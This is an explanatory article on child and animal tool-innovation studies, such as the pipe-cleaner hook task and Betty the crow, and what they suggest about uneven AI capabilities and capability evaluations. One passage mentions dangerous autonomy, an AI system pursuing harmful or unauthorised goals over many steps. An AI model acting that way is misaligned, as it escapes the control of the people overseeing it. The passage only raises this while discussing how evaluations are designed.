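# What animal and child tool-innovation studies reveal about uneven AI capabilities

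## What separates using a tool from inventing one?

Psychologists use the hook task to test whether a child can invent a simple tool. A small bucket with a wire handle and a sticker inside sits at the bottom of a clear plastic tube, out of the child's reach. The child is given a straight pipe cleaner and a piece of string, and has about a minute to get the sticker out. Most adults bend one end of the pipe cleaner into a hook and lift the bucket by its handle. Most children under seven don't think of this, but nearly all of them make a good hook as soon as someone shows them how.

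Sarah Beck, a developmental psychologist at the University of Birmingham, and her colleagues adapted this version from an experiment with a crow named Betty and published it in 2011. Researchers have since run it in more than a dozen countries, according to *After a decade of tool innovation, what comes next?* (Rawlings, 2022), and young children do badly in all of them. The result is odd because making a hook looks like a single ability, but it involves at least two.

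### Three problems with one tube

In the easiest version of the task, the experimenter offers a child two pipe cleaners, one straight and one already hooked, and the child picks one. This is tool use, which means using an object to reach a goal and includes choosing a suitable ready-made object. Four in five of the three- to seven-year-olds in Beck's study chose the hook.

In a harder version, the child gets only the straight pipe cleaner. The experimenter says "watch this", bends a second pipe cleaner into a hook, and keeps it. The child then has to copy the bend with her own pipe cleaner. Psychologists call this tool manufacture. In ordinary English that would cover making any tool, but in this literature it means making one after a demonstration.

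Without the demonstration, the child faces a problem of tool innovation. As Cutting, Apperly and Beck (2011) describe it in *Why do children lack the flexibility to innovate tools?*, she knows what she starts with (a straight pipe cleaner and a bucket in a tube) and what she wants (the sticker), but she has to work out the steps in between herself. Psychologists call problems with this kind of gap "ill-structured". A demonstration and a choice between two finished tools both fill the gap, though in different ways.

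The line between manufacture and innovation is less sharp than the two names suggest. In *Is tool-making knowledge robust over time and across problems?*, Beck, Cutting and colleagues (2014) split the demonstration into two steps. Children who had failed on their own first saw a finished hook, but not how it was bent, and had another thirty seconds to try. Only those who failed again watched the bending. Some children succeeded after seeing only the finished hook, so they had worked out the bending for themselves, but not the idea of a hook. Cutting and colleagues class this as manufacture, because the child has seen an example of the tool, and they class Betty's hook the same way. The rule is strict, but it usefully reserves "innovation" for cases in which the solver had to imagine the tool.

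The innovation gap is the difference between the success rate unaided and the success rate after a demonstration on the same task. Suppose that 10 children in 100 make a hook unaided and another 75 do so after seeing one made. The success rate rises from 10% to 85%, a gap of 75 percentage points. Children who succeed unaided never see the demonstration, but they count in both figures. A wide gap means that neither poor dexterity nor a failure to see what a hook is for can be the main obstacle. A narrow gap is harder to interpret because it appears both when nearly everyone invents the tool and when nearly everyone fails even after watching someone make it.

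### New tools and new uses

Rawlings, a psychologist at Durham University, says researchers usually define tool innovation as solving a new problem by either designing a new tool or using an old one in a new way. He warns that this definition may combine two separate skills. They could develop at different ages, and a child who is good at one may not be good at the other. Psychologists have not compared the two skills enough to know.

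Some tasks fall clearly on one side. In the water-displacement task, a prize floats out of reach in a tube of water, and the child can raise it by dropping in heavy objects. *Can object exploration or explanation-generation facilitate innovative problem-solving in 5–7-year-olds?* (Neilson, Cutting and Tecwyn, 2026) gave children this task alongside the hook task. It calls for a new use for an old object, because the child doesn't reshape anything.

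The hook task is harder to classify. Cutting and colleagues describe it as making a novel tool. Rawlings says that most of the children who have taken it were putting an old tool to a new use, because they already knew pipe cleaners from craft sessions at nursery and school. For a child who had never seen a pipe cleaner, he says, it would be a new tool. On this view, the label depends as much on the child's past experience as on what she does in the task.

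An animal, child or AI model's "existing repertoire" is whatever it could already do, or had already met, before the test began. An observer needs to know that repertoire to tell an invention from a habit. Rawlings describes a study in the Republic of Congo in which researchers gave BaYaka and Bondongo children pipe cleaners two weeks before the hook task. Few of the children solved the task, even though they had spent some of that time bending the pipe cleaners into necklaces and bracelets. Bending was therefore in their repertoire, and Rawlings suspects that they may not have understood what the task required. For crows, hook-making may be part of their natural behavior, in which case a crow that bends a wire has invented less than it seems.

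### Affordances and functional fixedness

Seeing that a pipe cleaner could become a hook means seeing what the object makes possible. The psychologist James Gibson coined the noun "affordance" for such a possibility. *Perceiving affordances and the problem of visually indiscernible kinds* quotes his definition of an environment's affordances as "what it offers the animal, what it provides or furnishes". An apple affords eating, and a thin hard edge affords cutting. Affordances depend on the animal as well as the object, since a rock that one animal can climb is an obstacle to another.

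A hook can be used to lift a bucket by its handle. A straight pipe cleaner can't, but it can be bent into a hook, and inventing the tool requires seeing that possibility while the pipe cleaner is still straight. Young children seem to recognise what a hook could do when the shape is in view, but they rarely think of the shape themselves. Neilson and colleagues cite an experiment in which three- to five-year-olds were over nine times more likely to make a hook if a hook shape was visible.

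An object's usual use can also keep people from seeing its other uses. Psychologists call this functional fixedness, and the standard demonstration is the candle problem, which Karl Duncker described in 1945. A person receives a candle, a book of matches and a box of tacks, and has to fix the candle to a wall so that it can burn. The neat solution is to empty the box, tack it to the wall and stand the candle on it. People miss this because the box is holding the tacks, so they see it as a container. The problem becomes easy if the tacks lie beside the box.

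About 75% of adults failed the candle problem in a 2004 study by Jessica Fleck and Robert Weisberg, as Rawlings reports. Similarly, in Frank and Ramscar's *How do Presentation and Context Influence Representation for Functional Fixedness Tasks?* (2003), only 23% of Stanford undergraduates given a written version thought of using the box. About half did when the names of the objects were underlined in the text. The failure rate also depends on how partly right answers are scored. In *Towards a Multi-level Exploration of Human and Computational Re-representation*, 37% of participants gave the right answer, 35% a partly right one and 28% a wrong one. The 75% figure is therefore specific to one way of posing and scoring the problem.

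Rawlings raises the possibility that children find the hook task hard for the same reason, because they know pipe cleaners as craft material and cannot see other uses for them. The results of the study cited in support, *Immunity to functional fixedness in young children* (German and Defeyter, 2000), fit this explanation poorly. In its children's version of the candle problem, a toy bear had to reach a high shelf, and the solution was to turn a box over and use it as a step. Seven-year-olds took 115 seconds on average to think of this when they first saw the box full of objects, but 29 seconds when the objects lay beside it. Five-year-olds took about 45 seconds with the full box and 56 with the empty one, a difference well within chance.

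There were only ten children in each group, but the same researchers repeated the experiment with a hundred children and got a starker result. Among seven-year-olds, 18% used the box when it had been full and 89% when it had not; among five-year-olds, the figures were 64% and 65%. German and Defeyter suggest that younger children have a looser idea of what an object is for, so they accept any use that somebody intends. Whatever the reason, the five-year-olds showed no functional fixedness on this task, yet children of that age do very badly on the hook task. Fixedness may contribute to that failure (Rawlings mentions one-year-olds who struggled to use a spoon by the wrong end), but it cannot fully explain it.

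### Competence and performance

A child who fails a test may lack the ability being tested, or may have it but be unable to show it. Psychologists distinguish competence, the underlying ability, from performance, which is what a person does on a particular occasion under the demands of a particular test. The terms go back to the linguist Noam Chomsky.

In the classic example, an adult covers a toy with a cloth, and a baby younger than about nine months usually does not look for it. The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget concluded that babies of that age do not understand that an object out of sight still exists. Many later researchers disagreed, as the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell recounts in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*. They attributed the failure to performance, arguing that the babies know the toy is there but may forget to search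 for it or be unable to coordinate the necessary movements.

It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake of crediting an animal with an ability it lacks because it performs well. Mitchell also retells the story of Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany who appeared to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans could not answer if he could not see the questioner's face, or if the questioner did not know the answer. Hans was reading people's expressions to learn when to stop tapping.

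Much of the hook task's design is meant to rule out innocent explanations for a child's failure. Letting children choose between two pipe cleaners checks whether they know that a hook would work, and the demonstration checks whether they can make one. Some experimenters also begin with a warm-up in which the child winds a pipe cleaner round a pen and sees that it keeps its shape, which shows her that it bends and that she is allowed to bend it. None of these checks proves that a child who still fails is incapable of inventing anything.

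### Language models, agents and the other "tool use"

The same questions arise for AI systems, and the answers depend on how people build those systems. A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. Developers first train it to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in huge quantities of text. After each prediction, a training program adjusts the numbers slightly to make the token that actually came next more probable. Developers then train the model further with examples of good answers and with rewards for answers that people or automatic checks rate highly.

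A language model's performance on a test can also understate its competence. A researcher can test a model's grasp of grammar by asking it whether a sentence is grammatical, or by comparing the probabilities it assigns to a correct sentence and a faulty one. Asking is the more demanding test, and Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, found that it can hide abilities that smaller models have, much as extra demands trip up younger children. Comparisons between models and people can also be unfair. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists as one cause that human participants often get instructions and practice trials, while models often get neither.

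Invention is harder to distinguish from existing repertoire in language models than in children. A five-year-old has probably never read about the candle problem, but a model's training text very likely contains the problem and its solution many times. If the model proposes tacking the box to the wall, that alone is not evidence that it invented the solution.

An agent is an AI model that takes a series of actions towards a goal, usually through software. The model produces only text or similar output, so it needs a surrounding program, the scaffold, to act. The scaffold passes the model a goal, reads its reply, carries out any action specified there, and passes back the result. The model then chooses its next action, and the cycle repeats until the job is done or somebody stops it.

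The AI industry calls part of this cycle "tool use", which can be confusing. A developer writes a software function, such as a web search or a calculator, and tells the model what it does and what inputs it needs. The model chooses when to call the function and writes a request in the right format, and the scaffold runs the function. This can take skill, especially with hundreds of functions to choose from. But someone else has designed, made and labelled the tool, so the model is doing the equivalent of picking the hooked pipe cleaner in the hook task. A function that runs whatever code the model writes is a less clear case, because an agent can use it to build a program that nobody supplied. Whether that counts as manufacture or innovation depends on what the agent had already seen.

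### Jagged capabilities

AI systems are often very strong at some tasks and weak at others that people find similar or easier, a pattern called a jagged capability profile. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, a 2023 paper by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues, is the source of the adjective. It reports a field experiment in which 758 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group did realistic work, some of them with access to GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. On eighteen tasks that suited the model, consultants with access worked faster and produced better results. On another task, chosen because it was beyond the model's abilities, those with access were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer. To a consultant, the two kinds of task did not look very different in difficulty. GPT-4 is long out of date, and so are the limits the experiment found, but the term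 is still used.

Calling a set of abilities "jagged" means judging it by what human adults find easy. By that standard, young children look jagged too. Rawlings points out that they master smartphones, several languages and complicated social rules at an age when they fail the pipe-cleaner-and-bucket task. This similarity does not show that uneven abilities in children and AI have the same cause.

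Uneven capabilities become a safety question when they affect dangerous autonomy, the ability of an AI system to pursue harmful or unauthorised goals over many steps without human help. Developers or outside examiners run tests, called capability evaluations, to try to establish what an AI system can do. If an examiner writes a working method into the agent's instructions, the evaluation tests whether the agent can use that method but not whether it could have invented it, much as giving a child a pipe cleaner already bent into a hook tests only whether the child can use the hook.

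## Why can young children use a hook but rarely think of making one?

Beck, Apperly and colleagues (2011), in *Making tools isn't child's play*, ran three experiments that show how much harder children find it to invent a hook than to choose or copy one. In the first, children chose between a straight pipe cleaner and a hooked one, and four in five chose correctly. This is weaker evidence of understanding than it sounds, because a child who guesses will be right half the time. If every child either knew the answer or guessed, about 60% knew it.

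In the second experiment, children aged three to eleven got a straight pipe cleaner, a long piece of string and some small matchsticks, and had to work out what to do with them. *Why do children lack flexibility when making tools?* (Cutting, 2024) reports that very few children aged five or under succeeded, compared with just over half at eight and 80% at ten. Those who failed then saw the demonstration. The experimenter never put the finished hook in the tube, so the children still had to work out how to use it. At least 80% of them quickly made a hook and fished out the bucket.

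The third experiment tested whether the warm-up with a pen, which shows children that pipe cleaners bend, would help. Children who did the warm-up performed no better than the others.

Cutting and colleagues got much the same result in their 2011 experiments. Of 24 four- to five-year-olds, 2 made a hook unaided and 19 more did so after a demonstration, an innovation gap of 79 percentage points. *Children's Difficulties Innovating Tools*, a conference poster by Cutting, Beck and Apperly on the same work, reports that 8 of 27 six- to seven-year-olds succeeded unaided and another 18 after the demonstration, a gap of 67 points. The gap is narrower for the older children because more of them thought of making a hook themselves.

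The same children also tried the reverse problem, in which they had to straighten a folded pipe cleaner so it was long enough to push a ball out of the middle of a horizontal tube. This was easier, but only 8 of the 24 younger children and 15 of the 27 older ones managed it unaided. Some of them may have succeeded by accident, since a folded pipe cleaner can open up when a child pushes on it. Solving one problem, or seeing its solution, did not make a child more likely to solve the other.

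Most children who failed the hook task poked around in the tube without trying to reshape the materials. Only 18% of the younger ones and 26% of the older ones altered the materials in any way. Most of the children who succeeded made a hook at once or after one failed attempt. Cutting and colleagues take this as a sign of insight rather than trial and error, though only ten children in the experiment succeeded.

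### Is the test unfair?

Unfamiliar material is unlikely to have kept the children from inventing a hook, at least in Britain, where children use pipe cleaners at school and where the warm-up with the pen made no difference. Children also have difficulty with problems that don't involve pipe cleaners. In one, they can get a peanut out of a tube by pouring in water to float it to the top. *Individual differences in children's innovative problem-solving are not predicted by divergent thinking* (Beck, Williams and colleagues, 2016) cites success rates for this problem of 9% at age four, 42% at six and 58% at eight.

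Children might also think that they aren't allowed to bend the experimenter's things. Cutting and colleagues tested this on 92 children, using a puppet called Heinz who supplied the materials. One group heard that Heinz had some things that could help them get the sticker, and the other heard that he had some things they could "make something with". In the first group, 9 of 45 children made a hook, compared with 14 of 47 in the second. The difference could easily be due to chance, although a sample of this size could miss a modest benefit.

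Jackie Chappell, a biologist at Birmingham, and her colleagues tried two other kinds of help in 2013. In one study, children had to wait ten seconds before starting and could play with the materials while they waited. In the other, the experimenter regularly prompted them to try something different, in case they were stuck on a bad idea. Neither worked, and Beck, who took part in the research, wrote that four- to seven-year-olds still found the task very difficult.

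Ten seconds is short, however. Neilson and colleagues gave 83 five- to seven-year-olds a minute beforehand and five minutes, rather than the usual one, for the task itself. Children who spent the first minute exploring the materials (46% succeeded) or explaining how they might use them (48%) did no better than those who tidied away crayons (50%).

Successful children in that study took 111 seconds on average, so many of them would have run out of time under the usual one-minute limit. Extra time may help particular children, but it hasn't obviously raised the overall success rate. In Beck and colleagues' first 2016 study, 19 of 40 children of about the same age solved the task within a minute.

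Neilson and colleagues also found that successful children handled and reshaped the materials more, and talked to themselves more about their plans. This fits poorly with the earlier account of sudden insight. Exploring may help only when children do it on their own initiative, or children who have a promising idea may simply have more to do and talk about.

### Self-control and flexible thinking

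"Executive function" is the set of mental controls that people need to pursue a goal, such as suppressing a habitual response, holding information in mind and switching between tasks. These abilities improve a great deal in early childhood, and the hook task seems to require all of them. A child has to stop poking with the straight pipe cleaner, remember what she has tried and move on to something new.

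If weak executive function explains the failures, children who make hooks should have better executive function. Beck and colleagues tested this in 2016 with 43 six- to eight-year-olds, of whom 20 made a hook unaided. To test self-control, they had each child press one button for a cat and another for a monkey, ignoring which side of the screen the animal appeared on. Other tests measured memory and switching between rules. None of the scores predicted who would make a hook.

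The first 2016 study also measured creativity, using tasks psychologists commonly give children. The children turned blank circles into as many different drawings as they could and listed uses for a brick and a blanket. Those who came up with more ideas were no more likely to make a hook.

Vocabulary was the only useful predictor of whether children made a hook. Those who did scored 74.5 on average in a test of word knowledge, compared with 64.6 for the rest. Beck and colleagues used this test as a rough measure of general intelligence, so brighter children may simply do better. With samples of about forty, the studies could easily have missed a weak link between making a hook and executive function or creativity, but they were less likely to miss one strong enough to explain why most young children fail.

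### Does the usual use of an object get in the way?

In German and Defeyter's box experiments, functional fixedness held back the seven-year-olds but not the five-year-olds. *Where innovations flourish*, a review of how hunter-gatherer children learn, cites several other studies in which five-year-olds outdid older children and adults at considering causes or uses of objects in innovative ways. Success in the hook task rises with age, but if fixedness were the main obstacle, it should fall, at least for a while.

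A related obstacle may still play some part. In *Is tool modification more difficult than innovation?* (2019), children received a straight pipe cleaner and a hooked one that was too big for the tube. They could have rebent the hook to fit or used it as a model for bending the straight one. Most preferred the oversized hook, but few fixed it, and they were less likely to end up with a working tool than children who had two straight pipe cleaners. According to Cutting, children may expect adults to give them the right tool for the job, and so keep trying to use the hook as it is.

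Children did better in a similar experiment. Karri Neldner and colleagues gave three- to five-year-olds a pipe cleaner that already had a hook at one end, but whose other end curled over and stopped it from going into the tube. The children only had to deal with the curl. Cutting reports success rates of 45% with the hook shape visible and 14% without it. This is the experiment in which children were reportedly nine times more likely to succeed, although the ratio of these two rates is about three. The visible hook clearly helped, but more than half of the children who had it still failed.

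### Having the pieces without putting them together

The remaining explanation, which the Birmingham group has favoured, is that the hook task is an ill-structured problem, in which the child must work out for herself how to get from the materials to the sticker. On this account, a young child may know that pipe cleaners bend and that hooks lift handles but still fail to make a hook, because she must recall both facts at the right moment and then combine them. To separate these two steps, Cutting, Apperly and colleagues (2014), in *The Puzzling Difficulty of Tool Innovation*, tested 110 children aged four to six. Half practised bending with the pen beforehand, and then all the children had a minute to try the hook task. As usual, few succeeded (13 of the 110), and the practice made no difference.

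The experimenter then showed the remaining children a finished hook, without showing how to make one. Among the five- to six-year-olds, 18 of the 22 who had done the bending practice then made a hook, compared with 9 of the 24 who had not. The practice apparently helped these children only once they had the idea of a hook. Among the four- to five-year-olds, 10 of 27 made a hook with practice and 6 of 24 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

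Cutting and colleagues conclude that the older children can combine the two facts but have trouble bringing them to mind, while the younger ones have trouble with both steps. The conclusion about the older children is well supported, but the one about the younger children is less certain. Cutting and colleagues describe the younger children as performing "at floor", or about as badly as the test can measure, yet more than a third of those with practice succeeded after seeing the hook. Some of the younger children also had trouble copying, since 16 of the 53 never made a hook without spoken help, even after watching someone bend a pipe cleaner.

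By about seven and a half, most children seem able to work out how to bend the material themselves. In Beck and colleagues' second 2016 study, 19 of the 23 children who failed to invent a hook made one as soon as they saw a finished example, without any bending practice, so they had lacked the idea of the shape.

Children who know they need a hook may still fail to make one from a new material. Beck and colleagues found in 2014 that children remember how to make a hook. As Cutting summarises the results, none of the four- to five-year-olds made one unaided at first, but 71% did so three months later, after a demonstration in the first session where they needed it. The children, especially those aged five and over, could also make hooks for different-looking tubes and buckets that posed the same problem. But after using a pipe-cleaner hook to get the bucket out of a tube, they didn't build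 a hook for the same tube from wooden dowels that fitted together. Children who had started with the dowels did no better with pipe cleaners.

The ill-structured account has a more serious problem. In 2011, Cutting and colleagues reasoned that if children have a general difficulty with ill-structured problems, those who do well on other such problems should also do well on the hook task, whatever their general intelligence. Beck and colleagues tested this in 2016 with the Six Parts Test, in which a child has five minutes to do some of each of six small jobs and must plan how to divide the time. The result was nearly the opposite of the prediction, because vocabulary predicted who would make a hook and scores on the Six Parts Test did not.

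This was one small study, and planning how to divide five minutes is not much like imagining a hook. But if two ill-structured problems can be so different, calling the hook task ill-structured doesn't explain much. The term is accurate, since the child must supply a missing step, but it leaves open why this particular step is so hard.

### Two tools at once

Colbourne, Auersperg and Beck (2024), in *Children's limited tooling ability in a novel concurrent tool use task*, propose, more specifically, that the hard part is imagining a spatial relation that does not exist yet. A child given a straight pipe cleaner has to picture both the hook and how it would catch the handle, whereas a child who has watched a demonstration has already seen both.

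In 1980, Elizabeth Bates and colleagues found that ten-month-olds would pull an object to bring a toy closer if the two were already touching, but failed if there was a gap, even though the pull needed was the same. Colbourne and colleagues suggest that school-age children have the same trouble with more complicated arrangements.

To test this without asking children to make anything, they built a clear plastic box called the "sticker slide". A ball with a sticker inside rests on a small platform, and a hinged gate blocks its way out. The child has two tools. A thick wooden dowel can push the gate open through a gap at the bottom, and a piece of drinking straw can knock the ball off the platform through a small hole higher up. In the easier version, the gate stays open once pushed, so the child can use one tool and then the other. In the harder version, a piece of sponge keeps the gate from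 staying open by itself, so the child must hold it open with the dowel while poking the ball with the straw.

Colbourne and colleagues based the comparison on a theory by Dorothy Fragaszy and Madhur Mangalam. In this theory, a person using a tool must keep track of both how the hand holds it and how its far end meets the target. Using two tools at once doubles the number of relations to track.

The 98 children came from two primary schools in Birmingham and were in three school years, with average ages of about five, seven and nine. Each child tried both versions and had up to three minutes for each.

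| Age group | Solved it with one tool at a time | Solved it with two tools at once | After a demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-year-olds (33) | 16% | 0% | Of 32 children, 8 needed a hint and 13 needed physical help |
| Seven-year-olds (32) | 60% | 34% | Of 21 children, 8 needed a hint and 1 needed physical help |
| Nine-year-olds (33) | 77% | 43% | All 18 managed by themselves |

The nine-year-olds showed a clear innovation gap. More than half did not think of using both tools together, but every child who needed a demonstration could then do it without further help. The study therefore shows that the gap is not limited to bending wire, or even to making tools.

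The result for the five-year-olds is less clear. Most of them needed extra help even after the demonstration, whereas some three-year-olds can copy a hook after seeing one made. Nearly two-thirds had also needed a hint on a simple warm-up box, where they only had to knock a ball off with a stick. Handling two tools may have been too difficult for them physically, which Colbourne and colleagues do not rule out. Older children who solved the puzzle took about 21 seconds to knock the ball off in both versions, which suggests that coordination was not their main difficulty, although this comparison leaves out the children who failed.

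Children who began with the easier version solved the harder one 35% of the time, compared with 15% for children who began with the harder one. The percentages in the table combine the two groups, so they probably overstate how many children would think of using two tools at once without preparation. The easier version probably taught some children that the gate opens, but 19 of the 70 failures in the harder version came from children who had pushed the gate open and still didn't see what to do next.

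These results fit the claim about spatial relations, but the experiment doesn't isolate them. The harder version also demands more attention and is less likely to be solved by luck. Colbourne and colleagues point out that a child could solve the easier version by sticking things into holes until something happens, which is unlikely to work when she has to hold the gate open. They didn't measure the children's spatial reasoning separately, so nobody knows whether the children who are good at it are the ones who invent tools.

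Still, their explanation fits the earlier results better than its rivals do. Encouragement, permission and time to explore have helped little, and none of them shows a child the missing shape. Seeing a hook does help, unless it looks like a finished tool. The explanation also accounts for the failure with the dowels, because the child has to imagine the hook again in a different material. It adds to the idea of an ill-structured problem by suggesting which part of the missing step children find hard.

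### At what age do half of children succeed?

Early papers usually give about eight as the age at which children can make a hook. Colbourne and colleagues pooled the results of earlier studies, fitted a curve to them and got 9.5 years for the hook task, against 7 for straightening a folded pipe cleaner. The year-and-a-half difference between the two hook estimates is large for such a simple measure.

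Much of the difference between the 2011 and pooled estimates of the age at which half of children succeed comes from how slowly success rises with age. Success is rare before five and common after about nine, but Beck and colleagues noted in 2016 that typically between a third and a half of children succeed throughout the years from five to eight. Their own two samples, with average ages of about six and a half and seven and a half, had success rates of 48% and 47%. When the rate stays this close to 50% for several years, a difference of a few percentage points can move the estimated age by a year or more. The 2011 estimate came from a single study, while the pooled one averages over many schools and procedures.

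The success rate on the hook task also depends on what counts as success. *It's not who you know* (Rawlings, Flynn and Kendal, 2026) found that children's friendships at school don't predict how they learn and invent. It also reports hook-task results for 256 children aged seven to eleven, mostly in north-east England. Within the three minutes allowed, 82% of the children got the sticker out, but only 140, or 55% of the whole group, did it by bending a hook. Another 60 dragged the bucket up the tube with the unbent pipe cleaner, and 10 improvised something else, such as a pincer.

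These children were 9.3 years old on average, so a hook-making rate of 55% agrees well with the pooled estimate. The two figures may not be independent, because Rawlings and colleagues drew the children from an earlier study that Colbourne and colleagues cite and may have included in their pool. A child who drags the bucket up without a hook also has no reason to invent one, so probably more than 55% could have done so. As a rough estimate, half of British children can make a hook by somewhere between eight and nine and a half, and a large minority can do so much earlier.

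### Children outside Britain

British schoolchildren grow up surrounded by ready-made objects, and adults teach them how to use most of them. Children who have to make more of their own things might be better at inventing tools. Mark Nielsen and colleagues tested this in 2014 with three- to five-year-olds from Bushman communities in South Africa, where children get less direct instruction and more often have to make their own toys. None of the 24 children made a hook from a straight pipe cleaner, and children in an Australian city did about as badly.

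Colbourne and colleagues take this and similar findings as a sign that the difficulty is cognitive rather than environmental. The South African result is weak evidence for that, because children of this age nearly always fail. If the true rate were 8%, as among Cutting's four- to five-year-olds, a group of 24 would contain no successes about one time in seven. The study does suggest that making playthings doesn't make preschoolers reliable at inventing hooks. It doesn't show whether such experience makes a difference at seven or eight, when fewer children fail and a difference could more easily appear.

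Circumstances also seem to matter. Neilson and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Kimberly Sheridan and colleagues in which 44% of four- to five-year-olds succeeded, several times the usual rate. Colbourne and colleagues note that older children visiting a museum also did unusually well in that study. According to the University of Birmingham, children are more likely to make a hook if they have first used a ready-made one, as crows in similar experiments had.

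Cutting, who has run many of these experiments, now thinks they focus too much on solitary invention. Outside the laboratory, people usually improve on things others have made, and children are usually around people they can learn from. Testing a child alone with an unfamiliar puzzle may therefore hide some of her inventiveness. The criticism is fair, but social hints have had mixed results so far. A finished hook helps many children, while an oversized one makes them do worse.

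The Congolese children made necklaces and bracelets out of their pipe cleaners, so they can hardly have failed the hook task because they didn't know that pipe cleaners bend or felt unable to bend them. Colbourne and colleagues count their failure as another replication, and in that sense it is a very strong one. But the jewelry also makes Rawlings's suspicion that the children misunderstood the task more plausible. They had ideas about what to do with a pipe cleaner, and may have found it strange that an adult had put a sticker at the bottom of a tube and was waiting for them to get it out. A low success rate by itself doesn't show whether children can't think of a hook or don't see the point of the exercise. A better test would use a problem from the children's own daily lives that a hook would solve.

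## Do crows, cockatoos and apes invent tools better than children?

The hook task began by accident with two captive crows. Researchers at the University of Oxford wanted to know whether the birds, Betty and Abel, would choose a hooked wire over a straight one to lift a small bucket of meat out of a vertical tube. Both were New Caledonian crows, a South Pacific species that makes stick tools in the wild. On the fifth trial, according to the university, Abel took the hooked wire and left Betty with the straight one. She tried it without success, then wedged one end under some sticky tape, bent the wire into a hook by pulling the other end with her beak, and used it to lift the bucket.

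Crows, and later rooks, cockatoos and orangutans, have bent hooks, which most children under seven don't think to do. This is weaker evidence than it seems that the animals are better inventors, because they and the children came to the task with different experience, and the animal results come from a handful of individuals.

### What Betty did and what she already knew

Weir, Chappell and Kacelnik (2002), in *Shaping of Hooks in New Caledonian Crows*, checked whether Betty's hook was a fluke. They put a straight piece of garden wire, nine centimetres long, on top of the tube and waited until one of the birds either got the food or dropped the wire where neither could reach it. Ten trials ended with food, which they called valid, and seven ended with a lost wire, which they called invalid. Betty got the food nine times, each time with a wire she had bent, and Abel got it once with a straight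 wire.

Betty succeeded in nine of the ten valid trials, but a trial only counted as valid if a bird got the food. Over all 17 trials, her success rate was 53%. That figure slightly understates her inventiveness, because dropping a wire shows clumsiness rather than a lack of ideas, and she had already bent at least one of the wires that fell into the tube. Either way, she made far too many hooks for the first one to have been an accident.

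She was also quick, on average starting to bend the wire about 35 seconds into a trial and using the hook six seconds later. In all but one case she first poked at the bucket with the straight wire, as children do, but then gave up on it. A bird that fully understood the problem might have stopped trying the straight wire after a few trials.

Betty was caught in the wild as a juvenile, about two years before the paper appeared. She had once spent an hour with pipe cleaners, a year before the experiment, and was not familiar with wire. She had seen and used ready-made wire hooks but had never seen anyone bend one. Weir and colleagues thought her technique was unlike anything wild crows did and would probably not work on natural materials. As far as they knew, she had also had no chance to learn it gradually through rewards.

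Abel never bent a wire, although he watched Betty make hooks several times and most children can make a hook after seeing it done. He rarely attempted the task, and in three trials he stole the food from Betty. He may have been unable to make a hook, or he may have found it easier to steal.

Weir and Kacelnik later gave Betty strips of aluminium in three experiments, described in *A New Caledonian crow (Corvus moneduloides) creatively re-designs tools* (2006). Some tasks required her to bend a straight strip, and others to straighten a bent one. She soon developed new ways to bend the strips, and she straightened the bent ones appropriately in four of five trials. This suggests she was not just repeating one fixed set of movements, since bending the bent strips further would have made them worse. But five trials are very few, and Weir and Kacelnik could not tell whether she understood and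 planned what she was doing. She sometimes probed with a strip before changing its shape, or changed one end and then tried to use the other.

### What wild crows do with sticks

Christian Rutz, a biologist at the University of St Andrews, told Science News, in *Betty the crow may not have invented her hook-bending tool trick*, that many people came to see Betty's hook as among the best evidence of insight in an animal. His group found a reason to doubt it. *Tool bending in New Caledonian crows* (Rutz, Sugasawa and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment in which 18 wild-caught crows in field aviaries needed tools to get food out of holes in logs. The crows made 85 hooked tools. Crows usually make these by snapping off a side branch and carving a hook from the joint where it met the main stem. This doesn't require bending, but 10 of the 18 birds also bent the tool's shaft, apparently to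 make it more curved.

Most of these birds held the stick underfoot and pulled or twisted it with the bill. One wedged its stick upright in a hole and pulled the shaft sideways, which was one of Betty's methods. The stems are springy, so a crow has to bend them well past the shape it wants. The same force bends soft wire sharply. A crow could therefore make a hook out of wire by treating it like a stick, without having a hook in mind.

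Rutz and colleagues suggest that bending may already have been part of Betty's repertoire. If so, she only appeared to invent it when she bent the wire. Weir and colleagues could not have known this in 2002, because few people had watched wild crows make hooks at close range.

Rutz and colleagues say it would have helped to give Betty a control task with the same wire but no need to bend it. For example, the food could have been placed so that she could push it out with a straight wire. If she had bent the wire anyway, her hooks would look like a by-product of how crows handle sticks. If she had bent it only when the bucket required a hook, the bending would more plausibly have been a response to the problem. Betty died in 2005, so nobody can run this test on her, but evaluators can build similar controls into tests of AI systems.

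The aluminium strips are a partial substitute, because Betty had to do different things to different shapes. She had also used wooden sticks, bamboo skewers and thin dowels in earlier experiments, and there are no reports that she tried to bend them. But those materials hardly bend, so even a crow with a bending habit might not have tried.

Rutz and colleagues' finding offers another explanation for Betty's behavior, one that doesn't require her to understand how hooks work or to be able to invent a solution to a new problem. The finding doesn't rule out either ability, and Rutz and colleagues don't claim to have shown that she lacked insight.

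Colbourne and Auersperg (2025), in *The flexible, the stereotyped and the in-between*, argue that Betty was an innovator even if she already had the habit of bending tools, because she applied it to a new material and for a new purpose. Wild crows bend the handle of a tool that already has a hook, whereas Betty used the bend to make the hook itself. They add that not every wild hook-making crow bends its tools, and that only some populations seem to make hooked tools. Betty may therefore never have had the habit.

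Their argument succeeds as a defence of the word "innovation", which covers new uses for old things. But they also concede quite a lot, because finding a new use for a familiar movement is a smaller achievement than imagining a hook and working out how to make one, which is what made Betty famous.

*Bending and Unbending of Tools by New Caledonian Crows* (van Buuren, Alfredsson and colleagues, 2021) later found that some other captive crows could bend or straighten materials to solve new problems. The birds seemed to differ in how they did it, but the most common method was trial and error, which is less impressive. Eight crows, including those that had solved earlier problems, then faced a new apparatus that required a different kind of unbending, and only one consistently solved both unbending tasks. Rutz and colleagues had already looked at preliminary results from eight captive crows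 in Alfredsson's thesis. Some of those birds never bent their tools, and those that did used the same techniques as wild crows.

*Folk Physics for Crows?* (Taylor, 2020) reviews growing evidence that New Caledonian crows cannot reason about causes they can't observe. A crow may still learn quickly which shapes work without knowing why.

### Animals with less of a head start

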